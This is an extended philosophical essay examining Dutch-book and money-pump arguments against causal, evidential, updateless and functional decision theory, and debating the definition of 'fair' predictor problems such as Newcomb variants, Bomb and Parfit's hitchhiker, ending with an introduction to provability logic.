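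This is a good reason to find Opt-Out more troubling than the other cases, but it adds a condition to the test. Agents who follow EDT also suffer sure losses when an event does intervene. In XOR Blackmail, a homeowner who follows EDT pays $1,000 if the predictor's letter about termites arrives. Suppose that before the predictor makes its forecast, someone offers, for $10, to bind her to refuse any such demand. She knows that she would otherwise pay. If the probability of termites is 1%, being a payer costs her 0.99 × $1,000 = $990 on average, so she buys the commitment.

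Declining that offer and then refusing to pay the blackmailer would have left her exactly $10 better off, whether or not she had termites. The arrival of the letter explains why her view would have changed, but the $10 is still a sure loss. If every sure loss counts, EDT fails along with CDT. If an intervening event can excuse the loss, someone has to judge which events do, and the two sides may disagree about that as well.

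Sure losses also arise in versions of the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters wake Beauty once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. "Halfers" think that on waking she should give heads a probability of one half, and "thirders" think one third. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) presents a Dutch book against thirders who follow CDT. Christopher Hitchcock had already found one against halfers who follow CDT, so a causal decision theorist is vulnerable on either view. Thirders who follow EDT face a Dutch book too.

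### Choosing a policy in advance

If the loss comes from a conflict between Monday and Tuesday, one remedy is for the buyer to do on Tuesday whatever CDT would have committed him to on Monday. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this policy-CDT. The buyer can opt out, or he can decline to opt out and then buy B1, B2 or nothing. Buying nothing is $0.20 better than opting out in every state, so policy-CDT never recommends opting out and avoids the sure loss.

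However, the buyer is no better off on average. By Monday the seller has already made her forecast, so no policy he adopts can affect the boxes. CDT therefore values the policy of buying each box using the probability that the box is full, and recommends whichever purchase looks better. He loses $0.25 on average instead of a certain $0.20, which would count as an improvement under a test that considers only sure losses.

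He would avoid both losses if he chose his policy from the standpoint of Saturday, before the forecast. A commitment to buy nothing would then look best, because committing to a box would make the seller likely to leave it empty. But choosing a policy this way can conflict with two-boxing. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine someone who decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint. A predictor examines him on Friday, and he faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If policy-CDT tells him to follow the plan he would have made before his first decision, he should take one box. Most causal decision theorists would find it hard to accept that this advice depends on his having had a trivial decision to make on Thursday.

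In another variant, the buyer's wife makes the Monday choice. The couple share a bank account and have the same beliefs and decision theory. If both follow ordinary CDT, she pays $0.20 to keep him away from the boxes. He has made no earlier decision, so it is unclear which plan policy-CDT would have him follow.

### Losing money as a couple

The variant with the wife also bears on an older objection to Dutch books across time. In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs (2009) attributes to the philosopher David Christensen the view that one person's beliefs at different times need not be consistent, any more than two people's beliefs must be. Suppose a husband is 60% confident that it will rain and his wife is 60% confident that it won't. A bookmaker sells him a $1 bet on rain for $0.60 and sells her a $1 bet against rain for $0.60. Together they are certain to lose $0.20, but neither has reasoned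 badly. On Christensen's view, neither has one person who buys the first bet, changes his mind, and then buys the second.

Briggs replies that inference and planning require some coherence over time, so a person's earlier and later selves should agree more than two strangers would. Opt-Out allows a more direct answer. The couple betting on rain lose because their beliefs differ, but the couple facing the seller have identical beliefs and follow the same theory, so an innocent difference of opinion can't explain their loss.

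The philosopher Brian Hedden raises a different doubt about losses across time. He argues that nobody chooses a whole sequence of actions at a single moment. On Monday the buyer can't choose to refuse both offers, because he knows he will buy a box on Tuesday if he can. Comparing him with someone who keeps all his money therefore means comparing him with someone who took an option he doesn't have. This is a reasonable defence of the Monday payment, but not of the purchase on Tuesday, when he could just walk away.

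### Expecting to reason badly

Briggs does not accept every Dutch book argument that relies on bets made at different times. Bas van Fraassen's Reflection principle requires a person's probability for a claim to match the probability she expects to give it later. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* notes that most philosophers find the principle implausible, even though anyone who violates it is open to a Dutch book.

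Christensen's example of a drug called LSQ shows why. LSQ makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Suppose a woman knows that a fair coin toss will decide whether she takes it. At present she thinks she has a 1% chance of being able to fly, whether or not she takes the drug. Briggs gives a general recipe for the bets, which in this case works out as follows:

- She sells, for $0.01, a bet that pays $1 if she can fly. The sale is void unless she takes the drug.
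- She bets $0.49 at even odds that she will take the drug.
- If she does take it, she buys back the flying bet for $0.99.

If she takes the drug, she wins $0.49 on the even-odds bet and loses $0.98 by selling the flying bet and buying it back. If she doesn't, she loses $0.49 on the even-odds bet. Either way she is $0.49 poorer, although all she did was expect the drug to mislead her.

Briggs therefore separates incoherence from self-doubt, which means suspecting oneself of incoherence. Under Briggs's test, bets reveal incoherence if they would lose in every possible world, and self-doubt if they would lose only in the worlds where the agent's beliefs would lead her to place them. In this example, if the woman takes the drug, can't fly and doesn't buy back the bet, she is $0.50 ahead. The loss depends on beliefs she would hold only under the drug, so it reveals self-doubt. But someone who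 responds to new evidence in a way that conflicts with her earlier conditional probabilities is incoherent by this test.

The buyer in Opt-Out pays to prevent a purchase he expects to regret. A drinker might similarly pay a friend to hold on to his car keys, but the drinker expects his judgement to be impaired. The buyer, a causal decision theorist, expects to be well informed on Tuesday and to follow what he takes to be the correct theory. If CDT is correct, he is paying to stop himself from choosing rationally.

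### Foresight and resolve

Another traditional objection is that a sensible person would see a Dutch book coming and refuse the first bet. This defeats the simplest extension of Adversarial Offer, in which the seller lets the buyer reverse his purchase for a small fee. A causal decision theorist may foresee that he would reverse it, and so never buy. Opt-Out avoids this objection in the same way as Gustafsson's Upfront Money Pump, in which the exploiter asks for payment first and makes the other offers only if the agent refuses, so looking ahead leads the buyer to pay.

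The post *Dutch-Booking CDT* uses another method. In Death in Damascus, a woman must either stay in the city or run, and Death has already gone wherever he predicts she will be. Suppose he is never wrong and she is equally likely to stay or run. CDT gives her a 50% chance of surviving. While making her choice, she may also buy a bet that costs 1 unit of utility and pays 3 if she survives. CDT values it at 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 units, so she buys it. Once she has acted, she sees no chance of surviving, so she accepts 0.5 units in exchange for a promise to pay 3 if she survives.

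| | First bet | Second bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She survives | +2 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| She dies | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

Foresight doesn't help her, because she will get the second offer whether or not she accepts the first, and refusing the first would mean giving up a bet that CDT values at 0.5 units. According to the post, EDT can't be exploited in this way. The loss this method produces shrinks as the action in question becomes less probable, and one commenter objects that adding side bets can change which action is best.

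A person might also avoid a Dutch book through resolute choice, making a plan and sticking to it. The buyer could plan on Monday to refuse both offers and then do so. Gustafsson examines six versions of this idea and rejects all of them. In the simplest version, the agent follows the plan even when she would prefer not to. Gustafsson considers that irrational, since her preferences already reflect everything she cares about. If she instead changes her preferences to fit the plan, she escapes the loss, but only by giving up the preferences that the argument was meant to discredit. If making a plan removes her ability to depart from it, she has gained an option that was not in the original problem, and an exploiter could make that option too expensive to use.

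She might also value keeping to her plans for its own sake, either as part of what she wants from an outcome or as a separate, higher-order preference. Gustafsson sees no reason to care about a past plan once the reasons for making it no longer apply. On the mildest version of this idea, she should keep to a plan unless she prefers to abandon it. That doesn't help the buyer, because on Tuesday, following CDT, she prefers to buy a box.

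These replies support the case against CDT, but they are a problem for anyone who wants to replace it with UDT. In counterfactual mugging, a UDT agent who has seen the coin land tails pays $100 because her earlier self would have committed to paying. If an agent has no reason to follow a past plan once its rationale has lapsed, she appears to make the same mistake as the resolute chooser. A supporter of UDT can reply that the rationale has not lapsed, but must then reject part of Gustafsson's defence of money pumps.

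### Series of offers that never end

If a sure loss proves irrationality, a rational agent should never suffer one. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003) describes infinite series of choices in which agents with no obvious fault suffer sure losses. In one, Ivan will toss a fair coin until it lands tails, and he offers Bill Gates an endless list of bets on when that will happen.

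| Bet | Bill loses | Bill gains | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 if it never lands tails | $3 if first tails is on toss 1 | $1.50 |
| 2 | $4 if first tails is on toss 1 | $9 if first tails is on toss 2 | $0.25 |
| 3 | $10 if first tails is on toss 2 | $21 if first tails is on toss 3 | $0.125 |

The list continues in this pattern, and every bet on it is favourable. But no matter when the first tails comes, Bill wins one bet and then loses $1 more than he won on the next. If he takes all the bets, he is certain to lose exactly $1. The first N bets together are worth 2 − 1/2ᴺ dollars on average, so each extra bet raises his average gain towards $2. He faces a sure loss only if he takes infinitely many bets.

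Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Dutch book arguments have no force in infinite cases. They don't think a series of individually rational choices can be irrational as a whole. In their view, agents in such cases may be unable to bind themselves to a future course of action, and this inability is not a failure of rationality.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, turns this into a general principle and rejects it. According to the principle, a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. This would excuse the sure loss in Opt-Out, because a buyer who followed CDT and could bind himself on Monday would commit to buying a box and never pay the $0.20. Meacham compares the principle to earlier attempts to excuse theories by appealing to randomised choices. The comparison suits Adversarial Offer, where a buyer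 without a coin can't randomise. A decision theory should also guide people who can't bind themselves, since they still have to make decisions.

Gustafsson defends money pumps by considering another infinite series. An exploiter offers ever larger sums, and the agent can stop and keep her winnings by refusing the next offer. If she accepts every offer, she must return everything and pay extra. If rationality required her to accept them all, she would foresee at the first offer that accepting leads to a loss, so she should refuse. Rationality therefore can't require her to accept them all. Wherever she stops, she could have had more, but Gustafsson holds that forgoing a sure gain is different from being exploited.

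This argument works because a refusal ends the series, which is not true in every infinite case. In Satan's Apple, also from Arntzenius and colleagues, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, at ever shorter intervals. The pieces are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and add up to 1. If she takes infinitely many, she will be banished from Eden and lose 10. Whatever she does with the other pieces, taking the one in front of her makes her slightly better off. She therefore takes them all and ends up with −9. Looking ahead doesn't help her, because refusing a piece wouldn't stop the later offers or change how she responds to them. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* likewise finds that such agents can be money-pumped although their preferences have no obvious defect.

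A critic of CDT can set these cases aside by restricting the test to finite series. One reason for this restriction is that any finite run of Ivan's bets, starting from the first, is worth taking. The argument against CDT still applies, since Opt-Out involves only two offers.

### A sure loss from a single decision

Sure losses don't depend on disputed expectations, but producing one with a fallible predictor usually takes more than one decision. The argument then needs disputed assumptions about how a person's choices at different times should fit together. The original Adversarial Offer avoids those assumptions because it needs only one decision, but its loss depends on a disputed expectation.

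If the seller's forecast is never wrong, the buyer's predictable loss is also a sure loss, because whichever box he chooses is empty and he loses $1 in every state he considers possible. CDT still recommends buying, because he must think at least one box is 50% likely to be full. Its calculation gives weight to an outcome in which he buys that box and finds $3, although he is certain this won't happen. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* also attributes CDT's failure in Sleeping Beauty cases to letting outcomes the agent knows are impossible influence the decision.

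Perfect prediction is possible at least in principle. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, the buyer is a deterministic computer program whose source code the seller knows. A causal decision theorist might respond, as Neal does for Newcomb's problem, that a buyer who may be inside the predictor's simulation has a causal reason to consider how his choice will affect the boxes.

Even if perfect predictors exist, it is odd for a test to depend so much on whether the prediction is perfect. With a forecast that is right 99% of the time, the buyer loses $0.97 on average, but the loss isn't sure because one buyer in a hundred gains $2. Raising the accuracy to 100% increases the average loss by only $0.03, yet only the resulting $1 loss would count in a test restricted to sure losses.

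The test must also specify when we judge which states are possible. A UDT agent who pays an honest Omega in counterfactual mugging suffers a sure loss from a single decision if we count only the states that remain possible after the coin lands tails, but not if we count those possible before the toss. The buyer's $0.20 loss in Opt-Out is sure whether we judge before or after the Monday payment. So whether UDT does better than CDT on this test depends on whether the agent should consider possibilities that her evidence has ruled out, which is what supporters and critics of UDT disagree about.

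## Counting only predictors that respond to behaviour

Another way to repair the test, besides counting only sure losses, is to ignore problems that reward or punish an agent for her decision procedure and keep those in which only her behaviour matters. Defenders of FDT call the remaining problems "fair". It would be unfair in this sense if an eccentric gave $1,000,000 to everyone except followers of CDT. Those followers would end up poorer than other people, but we would learn nothing about how well CDT chooses.

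### The condition in words

Yudkowsky suggested a restriction of this kind while working on FDT's predecessor, timeless decision theory (TDT). He called a problem "decision-determined" if the only facts about the agent that affect the payoffs are what she does and what others predict she will do.

Yudkowsky and Soares later built a similar condition into their case for FDT. They grant that a mind reader could pay only people who follow EDT, and that any theory can be disadvantaged this way. So they claim only that FDT appears superior to CDT and EDT in problems where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour "in the dilemma at hand". They also say they could not construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival. They call this promising, but lack a satisfactory definition of fairness.

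The requirement of accurate beliefs excludes the case in which FDT agents lose on average to dishonest muggers. The words "in the dilemma at hand" exclude a demon who pays people for what they would do in some other problem. The remaining requirement, that only behaviour matters, excludes the most cases. Under it, any two agents who behave alike must receive the same outcome, however they arrived at their behaviour. A predictor who rewards followers of the alphabetical rule and punishes everyone else breaks this requirement, because someone who picks the same option on its merits gets punished.

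Since predictors make mistakes, "the same outcome" has to mean the same chance of each outcome. Suppose Newcomb's predictor is right about CDT's followers 99% of the time, but right about people who two-box on a whim only 60% of the time. CDT's followers then average $11,000, and the whimsical two-boxers average 0.4 × $1,001,000 + 0.6 × $1,000 = $401,000. Both groups take both boxes but have different chances of each outcome, so this version of the problem is unfair. A fair predictor must be equally accurate about everyone who makes the same choice.

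Chance events don't disqualify a case if they affect followers of every theory alike, as the termites do in XOR Blackmail. That case therefore stays in the test, as does Adversarial Offer, where the seller responds only to which box the buyer will take. CDT and EDT still lose money under the restricted test, but FDT's loss to the dishonest mugger no longer counts. This is one reason critics suspect that FDT's defenders chose the restriction to suit FDT.

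### Is Newcomb's problem fair?

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the causal decision theorists Gibbard and Harper (1978) and Lewis (1981) argued that problems like Newcomb's unfairly punish rational behaviour. On this view, a follower of CDT can't help being one, and a predictor who leaves her box empty has decided to reward irrational people. If FDT's defenders may dismiss a predictor who rewards the alphabetical rule, CDT's defenders may want to dismiss Newcomb's predictor too.

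In reply to the complaint that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the predictor ignores how people reach their decisions. Someone who takes one box because "one" comes before "two" in the alphabet will find the million there if the predictor foresees that choice. They also think the complaint begs the question. It can explain why a theory with known faults does well in an isolated case, but it can't show that one-boxing is irrational, because that is what the two sides disagree about.

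The complaint also relies on an analogy with the smoking case. Refusing to smoke can't remove a lesion, and taking one box can't put the million in it. Yudkowsky tested this analogy by imagining a CDT agent who is offered two binding commitments. One takes effect before the forecast and would make her take a single box. The other takes effect before the cancer spreads and would make her refuse to smoke. She would accept the first because it makes the million more likely, and reject the second because it does nothing for her health. So even by CDT's standards, the forecast, unlike the lesion, responds to what kind of chooser she is.

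However, this doesn't show that the forecast responds to her choice once the predictor has left. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz asks what "depends" means in the fairness condition. If it refers to evidence, EDT will often outperform FDT. If it refers to what would happen if the agent acted differently, causal decision theorists will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on the contents of a box that the agent can't control. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which FDT does better over the long run in many fair problems, but he considers it "tailored to FDT".

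The comparison between people can be stated without the word "depends". It requires only that two-boxers fare alike and that one-boxers fare alike, which they do in Newcomb's problem if the predictor is equally accurate about all of them. A causal decision theorist can accept this and still two-box, because equal treatment of one-boxers doesn't show that any of them would have been worse off taking both boxes. If Newcomb's problem is fair in this sense, that is a reason to include it in the test, but not a reason to think that the people who end up richest chose rationally.

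### A predictor that simulated somebody else

A more serious difficulty is a problem that satisfies the condition but still disadvantages one theory. It was originally aimed at TDT but works equally well against FDT. The predictor offers the usual two boxes and tells the agent how it filled them. Before the agent came in, it simulated an FDT agent facing this same problem. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the simulated agent took one box, and nothing if it took both.

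An FDT agent reasons that the simulation will choose whatever she chooses, so she takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A CDT agent can follow the same reasoning, conclude that the box is full, and take both boxes for $1,001,000. If the transparent box held $999,999 instead of $1,000, the CDT agent would leave with almost twice as much as the FDT agent.

The contents are the same for everyone, and anyone who takes both boxes gets the same amount. The predictor doesn't need to know which theory the real agent follows. So the problem is fair by the definition above, and FDT does worse than CDT in it. Skalse's problem with two boxes is fair for the same reason, so every theory that gives a verdict still has a rival that outperforms it under the restriction.

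A second version uses ten boxes. The predictor simulates an FDT agent many times and puts $1,000,000 in the box that this agent is least likely to take, choosing the lowest number in a tie. An FDT agent does best by choosing at random, which gives her a 10% chance of getting the money. Anyone else can work out that the ten boxes tied, so the money is in box 1. With a thousand boxes, the FDT agent's chance falls to 0.1%, while anyone else can still win every time.

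Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a game that punishes anyone who acts like a copy of an FDT agent, and suggest that each theory should face the version aimed at itself. A CDT agent would then have to act differently from a copy of a CDT agent. If we apply this idea to the simulation problem, the predictor simulates a CDT agent before meeting one. The simulation takes both boxes, so the opaque box stays empty and the CDT agent leaves with $1,000. The FDT agent gets $1,000,000 in her own version, so the ranking of the two agents reverses.

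Schwarz's Procreation case can be treated the same way. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist and be miserable than not exist. His father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the son would probably not exist, so FDT recommends that he have them, and he is miserable. A CDT follower whose father also followed FDT stays childless and is happier. Defenders of FDT reply that in a fair version each man's father would follow the same theory as his son, in which case the CDT follower would probably never have been born.

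Translating a problem in this way is plausible when the simulated agent stands in for the real one. But Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no principled, general method for turning a problem that is unfair to one theory into an equivalent problem for another, so a critic can say that they translate only the problems FDT loses.

### Predictors that use a proxy

The simulation problem meets the requirement that the predictor respond to behaviour, though critics of the problem might want it excluded. Many ordinary predictions don't meet the requirement. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill imagines that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and that the predictor goes by nationality alone, without modelling anyone's reasoning.

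Suppose that half the participants are Scots, that 80% of the Scots and 20% of the English take one box, and that the predictor fills the opaque box for Scots only.

| | Takes one box | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Scot | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| English participant | $0 | $1,000 |
| Average over everyone who makes this choice | $800,000 | $201,000 |

One-boxers are richer on average, but only because most of them are Scots. A Scot who takes both boxes gets $1,000,000 more than an English participant who does the same, so the problem is unfair. Like CDT, FDT recommends taking both boxes, because a person's nationality doesn't vary with the output of her decision procedure. EDT also recommends taking both if she knows her nationality and how the predictor works, since she then already knows what the opaque box holds.

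MacAskill regards FDT's answer as a failure. He thinks the appeal of one-boxing never depended on whether the predictor was running a simulation, and most ways of predicting a choice don't involve one. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* accepts that FDT recommends two-boxing here and maintains that this is correct, whatever first motivated the theory. The table supports the defence in this case, because no participant of either nationality would gain by taking one box. The averages are therefore a poor guide to what any of them should do.

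MacAskill also objects that there is no sharp line between a statistical regularity and a prediction, although FDT treats them very differently. The fairness condition has a similar problem. Suppose the predictor runs a perfect simulation 90% of the time and otherwise predicts that Scots will take one box and English participants will take both. Scots then average $1,000,000 if they take one box and $101,000 if they take both, while English participants average $900,000 if they take one box and $1,000 if they take both. The problem is strictly unfair because two people who behave alike can get different amounts. But one-boxers of either nationality do $899,000 better than two-boxers of the same nationality, and it would be odd to dismiss that result because Scots get a small, irrelevant bonus.

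The 2026 post *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* proposes a version of FDT that handles such mixtures by degrees. The agent starts with CDT's recommendation, then looks for processes that mirror her own decision-making and weights each by the probability that the link is real. She departs from CDT only when doing so raises her expected payoff. According to the post, she should two-box against a predictor who relies on nationality, usually two-box against a shrewd person with good instincts, and one-box against a true simulator.

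The verdict about the shrewd person is hard to reconcile with the post's rule. When the box would otherwise be empty, one-boxing costs $1,000 and gains $1,000,000 if the link is real, so a probability above 0.1% that the link is real is enough to justify one-boxing. A person with good instincts might well think the link is that likely.

How much the restriction leaves out depends on what real predictors are like, a question raised by Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds someone dying of thirst in the desert and will take her to town only if he thinks she will pay him once they arrive. Under both CDT and EDT, she should not pay once she is safe, so a driver who foresees this will leave her there. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* uses the case to argue that FDT helps with practical problems, since people constantly reveal what rules they follow. A commenter objects that a human driver reads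 facial expressions and doesn't run the hitchhiker's algorithm, so FDT gives her no reason to pay.

If the commenter is right, the hitchhiker's problem is fair only when her face reveals nothing except what she will do. But a nervous person who would pay may look less trustworthy than a calm liar. Most of the human judgements that make such problems realistic would then fail the condition, at least slightly, and we would learn little about ordinary life from a test restricted to strictly fair problems.

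### Opponents who look behind the choice

Some opponents respond to an agent's reasoning because they have good reason to, while others can't respond at all. In a symmetrical version of the ultimatum game, two players each name a whole number of dollars. If the numbers add up to $10 or less, each player gets what they named. Otherwise, both get nothing. One player follows a theory like FDT, and her opponent is a rock with "$9" painted on it. She can't influence the rock, so she names $1 and the rock "wins" $9.

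If her opponent follows the same theory, symmetry limits each of them to $5 on average. Each would earn more as a rock, but she can't become one. An opponent who sees that she chose $9 to force a concession will refuse to make one. Naming $9 therefore earns $9 for a rock but nothing for a reasoner, so the problem is unfair, and defenders of FDT set it aside.

Critics find this too convenient, because the only odd thing about the opponent is that it follows the theory under discussion. They also argue more generally that if a theory's followers concede $9 to the rock, the rock gets $9 against a follower, while another follower in its place would average at most $5. If a theory's followers refuse to concede, they get nothing against the rock, although anyone who named $1 would have got $1.

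The refusal is costly even though the problem is fair, since the rock treats everyone who names $1 alike. A theory that does well on fair problems must therefore concede to rocks. If its followers also refuse to let reasoners bully them, they have to consider how an opponent came to its demand, so the theory helps create an unfair problem for anyone who plays against them.

One answer is that somebody must have painted the number on the rock. If that person planted the rock to make money, the player is dealing with them, and she can concede with probability just under 5/9. The planter then earns slightly less than $9 × 5/9 = $5 on average, so planting the rock is no better than asking for an even split. This policy costs the player about $0.44 on average when nobody planted the rock to make money.

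Differences in reasoning power cause similar trouble. Suppose a clever agent calculates what Newcomb's predictor forecast, then treats the contents as settled and takes both boxes. The predictor can't follow all her reasoning, but it can foresee that she will take both, so it leaves the opaque box empty. A simpler agent who takes only the opaque box gets the million. If the clever agent took only that box for reasons too complicated for the predictor to follow, she might still find it empty. Her payoff depends partly on how easy she is to predict, which makes the problem unfair.

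Excluding this case has a drawback, because people who bargain do benefit from being easy to read, and sometimes from being hard to read. *Pragmatic FDT* describes an agent who can tell whether she is inside the predictor's simulation. She takes one box in the simulation and both in the real room, so she leaves with $1,001,000. Whether her success counts as unfair depends on whether her choice in the simulation is part of her behaviour.

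### Behaviour in situations that never arise

The version of the FDT paper that Schwarz refereed for a journal stated the condition in terms of "actual and counterfactual behavior", while the version discussed above says only "behavior". The difference matters in counterfactual mugging, where Omega pays $10,000 after heads to anyone who would have handed over $100 after tails. Nobody has to do anything after heads, so two people can behave identically, yet one gets $10,000 and the other gets nothing. The outcome is fair only if what they would have done after tails counts as behaviour.

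| Problem | Counting only what the agent actually does | Counting what she would do in other situations too |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, with a predictor equally accurate about everyone | Fair | Fair |
| Newcomb's problem, with a simulation of a fixed FDT agent | Fair | Fair |
| Newcomb's problem, with an agent who can recognise a simulation | Unfair: she gets $1,001,000 and other two-boxers get $1,000 | Fair, if her choice in the simulation counts |
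| Counterfactual mugging by an honest Omega | Unfair | Fair |
| Newcomb's problem, with a predictor who goes by nationality | Unfair | Unfair |
| Demanding $9 from an opponent who concedes only to rocks | Unfair | Unfair |

Counting hypothetical behaviour keeps more problems in the test, but it means judging whole policies instead of single choices. MacAskill's Bomb case illustrates this. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right costs her $100. Taking Left is free, but the predictor has put a bomb in it if he forecast that she would take Right. He errs once in a trillion trillion times. She sees the bomb in Left and a note saying that he expected her to take Right. She is alone in the universe and will never face a predictor again.

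Under FDT, she should take Left and burn to death. People who would take Left almost never find a bomb there, while people who would take Right always pay $100. With an error rate of 10⁻²⁴, the policy of taking Left is cheaper on average unless she values her life at more than $10²⁶. MacAskill replies that she can see the bomb. His principle of Guaranteed Payoffs is that someone who is certain of each option's payoff should take the option with the highest.

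*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* endorses taking Left and notes that the example describes the one case in a trillion trillion where that choice goes wrong. In the comments, one reader argues that a predictor can evaluate how a person would respond to an observation even if she never makes it, so a thought experiment may describe a situation that her own policy rules out. Another reader finds this incoherent because anything that is happening to someone must be possible.

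*Pragmatic FDT* explains the disagreement by distinguishing two kinds of predictor. A "straight" predictor knows what the agent will do and acts on it without visibly changing her situation, as in the original Newcomb's problem. A "counterfactual" predictor knows what she would do in a situation that may never occur. Bomb needs a counterfactual predictor, because the note can carry information only if the predictor has worked out how she would respond to reading it. *Pragmatic FDT* compares this to an extortionist who attacks only companies that would pay. A company that never pays does well overall but suffers badly in the rare case where the extortionist misjudges it.

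If hypothetical behaviour counts, Bomb satisfies the fairness condition, but this shows only that people with the same policy face the same risks, not what the agent should do. Someone who thinks a policy's average success is irrelevant once the agent can see the bomb will reject FDT's answer even if the problem is fair. If hypothetical behaviour doesn't count, the test excludes Bomb, but it also excludes counterfactual mugging, where FDT outperforms EDT on average.

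### When do two agents face the same problem?

Fairness requires that people who behave alike do equally well, but comparing theories also requires that their followers face the same problem. Skalse distinguishes three senses in which they might:

- Two situations are *physically* equivalent if they have the same possible states and actions, and the same actions lead to the same consequences with the same utilities.
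- They are *experientially* equivalent if the agents observe the same things before choosing.
- They are *epistemically* equivalent if the agents assign the same probability to every proposition when they choose.

In Skalse's own case, the contents of the opaque box depend on what theory X permits, and everyone finds the same boxes. A follower of X and a follower of a rival theory are therefore in physically and experientially equivalent situations, but their beliefs differ if they know which theories they follow. The follower of X treats taking the opaque box as evidence that X permits taking it, and hence that the box is empty, while her rival has no reason to infer this. If two problems are the same only when they are epistemically equivalent, the two face different problems, and the case doesn't show that anyone outperforms X. The same reply answers the simulation problem aimed at FDT,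 since only a follower of FDT sees her choice as evidence about the simulation.

It also removes some comparisons that FDT's defenders want to keep. Suppose an evidential and a causal decision theorist face Newcomb's problem, and each knows which theory they follow. The evidential theorist expects to take one box and is 99% confident that the opaque box is full, while the causal theorist expects to take both and is 99% confident that it is empty. Their situations aren't epistemically equivalent, so we can't judge which theory does better from the fact that the evidential theorist leaves with a million. The comparison is valid only if neither can predict their own choice, and Skalse notes that this consequence may seem undesirable.

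The physical sense suits causal decision theorists better, although they must add that the boxes actually have the same contents. One-boxers and two-boxers usually find different contents in Newcomb's problem, while Skalse's boxes have the same contents for everyone. A strict physical standard therefore rules out the comparison in Newcomb's problem and allows the one in Skalse's case, which is the opposite of what a defender of FDT would like.

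One might instead say that X chooses correctly in Skalse's case even though its followers get less. They get $1,000 if X recommends the transparent box and would get nothing if it recommended the opaque one. But a rival who takes the opaque box and finds $2,000 doesn't seem to have made a mistake either, so what is rational would depend on which theory a person already follows. Skalse suspects this amounts to saying that the two agents face different problems after all.

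### Whom the restriction favours

MacAskill, quoted in *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, objects that it is a weak argument to say FDT does best in a class of problems without defining the class or explaining why it is interesting. According to the *Defense*, fairness does need an exact definition, but Yudkowsky and Soares have made a good start.

The debate resumed in 2026, when a critic of FDT argued that Newcomb's problem is itself unfair because it too ties an agent's wealth to her judgement about a decision problem. The critic added that if FDT's defenders count only gains that come from an agent's algorithm, then CDT's defenders may count only gains that her act causes. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* replied that the restriction is not specific to FDT. It assumes that the agent knows everything about the set-up in advance, including which simulations she might be in, and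 that predictors can simulate her but can't inspect her theory. If predictors could inspect her theory, any problem that pays $1,000,000 only to followers of CDT would have a mirror image that pays only followers of FDT.

This is a good reason not to count either of those problems on its own, since their payoffs don't depend on the agent's choice. It is a weaker reason to discard problems in which her procedure and her choice both matter, such as the one where the predictor usually simulates people but sometimes goes by nationality. In that problem, her choice still makes a large difference to the payoff, even if she also gets a bonus for some unrelated trait.

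The assumptions in *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* might not favour FDT as much as its author expects. A commenter makes the same point as Neal, that an agent who may be inside the simulation has a causal reason to take one box. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that she is the simulated agent, and cares about what the real agent receives, taking one box has a 50% chance of causing a $1,000,000 gain and costs at most $1,000. CDT and FDT would then both recommend one-boxing. They would still disagree about accurate predictors that can't contain anyone who might be her, though such predictors may not contain anything like her algorithm either.

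FDT's answers may also be too indefinite to score. FDT requires an agent to work out what would follow if her algorithm produced an output that it doesn't produce. In *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, jessicata (2026) argues that there are no facts of this kind for FDT to use, and that the theory is therefore ill-defined. The comparison between people doesn't need such facts to sort problems into fair and unfair ones. But if jessicata is right, we can't use it to work out how FDT's followers would do in the fair ones.

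The restriction is more than a list of problems that FDT wins, since one could defend it as the widest class in which some theory might do best. A causal decision theorist could propose a narrower class, in which nothing in the environment responds to predictions of the agent. CDT does as well as any theory there, and FDT gives the same advice. Yudkowsky's class adds predictors who respond to behaviour, which real agents do meet, at least in approximate form. If the class also included predictors who respond to the theory itself, no theory could win. But the informal condition already allows the predictor who simulated a fixed FDT agent, as well as Skalse's boxes, and these problems prevent any theory from winning.

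## What can be proved about fair problems

Nobody can prove much about fair problems until "theory", "problem" and "same behaviour" have exact meanings. Benja Fallenstein, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defined them by treating agents and their surroundings as formulas of mathematical logic. In this setting, a critic can still build a fair problem against any theory, but a version of UDT is optimal by a weaker standard that some other rules fail to meet.

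### A logic of provability

Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. Numbers can encode sentences, proofs and computer programs, so PA can express claims about what a program does and about what PA itself proves. Provability logic (GL, after Gödel and Löb) adds the operator □ to propositional logic, where □A means "PA proves A". ⊥ stands for a contradiction, so ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent. *A primer on provability logic* explains that a formula is a theorem of GL exactly when PA proves every arithmetical sentence of that form, so GL can be used as shorthand for reasoning inside PA.

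The results below rely on two facts about GL. One is Löb's theorem: if PA proves □A → A, then PA proves A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives the matching axiom of GL, □(□A → A) → □A. If A is a contradiction, Löb's theorem yields Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that PA can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

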